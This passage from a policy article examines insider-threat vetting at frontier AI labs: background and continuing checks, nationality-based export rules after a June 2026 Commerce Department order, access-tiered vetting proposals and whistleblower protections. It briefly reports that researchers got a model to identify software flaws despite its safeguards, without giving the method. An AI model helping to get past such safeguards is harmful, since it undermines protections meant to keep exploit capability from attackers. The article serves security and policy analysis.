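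An honest employee can also become a threat if coerced by a foreign agency, which might threaten the employee's relatives or exploit a debt. Catherine Marinis-Yaqub, a former CIA officer who now works for a security firm, told The Straits Times that she teaches executives to recognise spies in what look like chance encounters at gyms and coffee shops. Victims have strong reasons to hide coercion, so public cases probably understate how common it is.

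### What each check can find

| Measure | What it can find or stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Background check before hiring | False qualifications, criminal records, undisclosed ties to a rival or government | People with clean records who change their minds later |
| Continuing checks | New debts, an undeclared second job, unusual downloads | Slow copying that looks like ordinary work |
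| Access limited by role | Theft by anyone whose job doesn't need the material | Misuse by those whose job does |
| Two-person approval | One person copying weights or switching off a safeguard alone | Two people working together, or an approver who doesn't look |
| Government security clearance | Foreign contacts and money problems that a private employer can't investigate | Cleared people who later turn, and most foreign staff, who can't get one |

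Ding's case shows the limits of a check before hiring. Google hired him in 2019, about three years before the alleged uploads began, so even a thorough investigation then might have found nothing. Continuing checks had a better chance of catching him, because he had a business in China to hide and was moving files to a personal account.

Two-person approval works whatever the employee's motive. It also gives some protection to an employee under coercion, who can truthfully tell a blackmailer that they can't copy the weights alone. But it covers only actions that pass through a controlled system, so it can't stop a researcher from describing a training method to a friend.

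Access limits are easy to set up but unpopular with researchers who want to see each other's work. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told The Indian Express that anyone with access to its code could see technical details of many projects. Some employees had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board, and concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show the programme is working. One of the article's sources said that a senior executive reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026.

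Any check for suspicious people has a problem with false alarms, because spies are rare. Suppose four of a lab's 4,000 employees are spies. A check that catches three of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag about 203 people, about 200 of them innocent. A flag like that can justify an interview or a temporary limit on access, but not dismissal.

A security clearance involves a deeper investigation, but a company can't grant one. A government agency has to sponsor the person, who normally must be a US citizen. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) finds that existing hiring and clearance procedures are too slow to bring outside AI experts into government during a crisis. Requiring clearances throughout a lab would add thousands of people to the same system. People with clearances also sometimes leak secrets, as Edward Snowden did after copying the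 NSA's files.

Labs have started to hire counter-intelligence specialists. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes recruitment by OpenAI and Anthropic, and the workforce data firm Revelio Labs told The Straits Times that this kind of hiring is new at frontier AI firms. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA, and a former NSA director sits on OpenAI's board. Advisers and board members can improve a vetting programme, but outsiders can't tell from their appointments which checks an ordinary engineer goes through.

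### What labs have promised and what the law asks

In the 2023 White House commitments, companies promised to restrict unreleased model weights to people whose jobs require access, and to set up a robust programme for detecting insider threats. The commitments did not mention background checks.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more specific. Its security appendix lists background checks on employees and contractors who have or might reasonably obtain access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control that access. Signatories can use another measure if it achieves the same aim. The Code lets each company decide how thorough the checks are, so one lab might verify degrees and look for criminal records while another investigates foreign business ties.

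California's SB 53 does not require developers to vet anyone.

Company policies also leave gaps. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which covers employees, to exclude sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. Anthropic was candid about a hard problem, but the narrower standard left out the people a foreign intelligence service would most want to recruit.

President Trump offered labs help with security in June 2026. Section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence and energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI. These partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, as well as shared threat intelligence, joint attack exercises and better security for data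 centres. Companies can decline, and an agency could comply with the memorandum without vetting any employees.

Government help would be useful because a lab can't search intelligence files to see whether an applicant's former employer is a front for a foreign state. But it would also give the government influence over who works at a private company. Officials who can use unreleased models are insiders too, and the voluntary testing scheme in the executive order that Trump signed the same month makes their access subject to insider-risk protections.

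There is a case for making some vetting compulsory. RAND reviewed compliance regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, which assume that market forces alone don't produce adequate safeguards. AI labs have a similar incentive problem, since they bear the cost and delay of vetting but much of the harm from a theft falls on the public.

### The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June

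Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, and only selected partners could use Mythos 5 for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and their report reached the government.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before exporting either model anywhere or giving access to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, adds that the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

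The requirement applied to people inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". Under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign person in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the order covered its foreign employees.

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to reverse the order, arguing that it took the best models away from defenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

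Foreign staff regained access in stages. On 26 June, a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms. The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

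Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, in return for the US lifting export controls, the company agreed to look for security risks and fix them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity.

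None of these published commitments covers staff vetting. The reported trigger was a flaw in a model's safeguards, and no official publicly accused an Anthropic employee of anything. Foreign researchers lost access because the government responded with a tool that sorts people by nationality, although the problem had little to do with nationality.

The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel to treat a model as a controlled item and access to it as an export. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. One provision the department cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners from every country. An Anthropic customer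 with employees in Canada had sued by the end of June. Because the department withdrew the controls so quickly, labs still don't know whether it could lawfully impose them again.

### Foreign-born researchers

Supporters of tighter rules point out that a spy does not need to steal a whole model to obtain something valuable. Amy Kremer, chair of the advocacy group Humans First, argued in comments reported by Mint's *AI national security threat* that information about a lab's research plans, partners and adversaries is valuable too. Foreign governments may also have more leverage over their own citizens, particularly those with family at home. Ding was a Chinese national, and Alfozan is a Saudi citizen.

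Two cases can't show how much nationality raises the risk, and a rule based on nationality can miss the cases that prompted it. Alfozan was a lawful permanent resident of the United States, according to Mint. Export regulations don't count permanent residents as foreign persons, so a licence rule using that definition would not have applied to him, though it would have applied to a Canadian colleague on a work visa.

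The labs also depend heavily on researchers from abroad. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the US were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. A nationality rule would affect many of them, but not all, because some are now citizens or permanent residents and others are Americans who studied abroad. The article also cites a finding that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier.

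Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* warned that applying the June rule to every lab might make developing frontier models unprofitable or even illegal, because so many foreigners work on them. Just Security, citing The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*, reports that administration officials had floated barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models before the letter, but industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order.

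Excluding these researchers to keep secrets from China could lead some of them to work there. China recruits actively, and anyone who leaves a US lab takes years of knowledge about training methods with them.

Employment law limits what labs can do on their own. When hiring or firing, the Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from discriminating by citizenship status against citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars discrimination by national origin and also protects workers on temporary visas. Both laws have exceptions tied to national security, but an employer's general worry about espionage doesn't qualify. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that the company's export-compliance checks placed unlawful extra demands on permanent residents. A lab that stopped interviewing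 people born in China would take a much larger legal risk.

### Published rules based on access

Just Security proposes that the government publish a framework in which the depth of vetting depends on what an employee can access. The framework would follow the example of the technology control plan, a written procedure that defence contractors and chip makers have used for decades to manage foreign employees' access to controlled technology.

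| What the employee can do | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and government watch lists |
| Query unreleased models, or run weapons or cyber evaluations | A review of travel, contacts and financial ties abroad |
| Move raw weights or disable safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, continuing checks, and criteria adapted from government clearances |

The plan would also record employees' prompts to internal models and the outputs. Most industries only need to log who opened a file, but a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file. An employee testing whether a model can design a weapon might receive a design that the law forbids them to see.

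Some employees would still need individual licences. Chinese nationals have no general exception like the one for citizens of partner countries. Under the separate rules for military technology, the government's policy is to deny them licences. According to the article, labs can be expected to exclude them from certain weapons evaluations, but not from frontier models in general.

This approach is better than the June letter because labs would know the rules in advance and most foreign staff could keep working, but it is less neutral about nationality than it first appears. The second level borrows two criteria from an arms-export rule: regular travel to certain countries and continuing contact with their nationals. A researcher from Shanghai who phones her parents every week and visits each winter meets both. Reviewers would need to ask what the contact involves, or the test would in effect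 become a nationality rule.

The same levels of vetting should apply to American citizens, who can also be bribed or blackmailed. The article focuses on foreign staff because export law does, but a lab worried about sabotage should check everyone who can alter its weights.

California's law on background reports also complicates vetting. An employer that uses an outside investigator must tell the candidate about the inquiry, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy of the report. But a counter-intelligence specialist told the Senate Judiciary Committee that companies can't share such an assessment with the person it concerns. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive evidence and give the lab only a recommendation, or that Congress override the state's procedures for a few defined roles.

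Either solution would protect sources, but an employee could lose access without learning why. The false-alarm calculation shows how often that might happen to an innocent person. An independent reviewer with a clearance could at least examine the evidence on the employee's behalf.

### Protecting staff who report danger

If decisions to remove someone's access are secret, a lab could also easily use them to punish a critic. It could claim a security concern, and the employee would struggle to prove otherwise. Foreign staff are especially vulnerable because many depend on their employer for a visa and, if they lose the job, usually have up to 60 days to find another sponsor.

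The two purposes have already conflicted at OpenAI, which dismissed a safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He later said that the document was a harmless set of ideas he had shared with outside researchers, and that the company had earlier reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing their vested shares unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

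According to the California Legislature's summary of SB 53, a frontier developer may not use a policy or contract to stop a covered employee from reporting certain dangers, or retaliate against one who does. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. An employee who wins a case can recover attorney's fees.

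Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, and a good-faith belief is enough to use it. Reports that reach officials are exempt from the state's public records law, which reduces the chance that a newspaper's records request will expose whoever wrote them.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the payroll system and finds evidence of danger would probably not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law would still protect a report of illegal conduct. SB 53 also doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist.

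An employee on the risk team might learn that hundreds of colleagues can copy a model's weights. If the lab promised strict access limits in its published framework, it may be breaking SB 53, and the employee can safely tell the attorney general. If the lab promised only "appropriate" controls, the employee would need to show a specific and substantial danger, which is much harder before anyone has stolen anything.

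Monitoring can also undermine the anonymous channel. Suppose three people opened an internal report on a dangerous test result, and an anonymous complaint about that result arrives the next day. Anyone with the access logs can guess who wrote it. A lab can reduce this risk by separating the team that receives complaints from the team that searches the logs. It can also require someone outside both teams to approve any search or loss of access that affects a person who may have complained. These rules would prevent the security team from secretly using its tools to find a whistleblower, while still letting it investigate a suspected theft.
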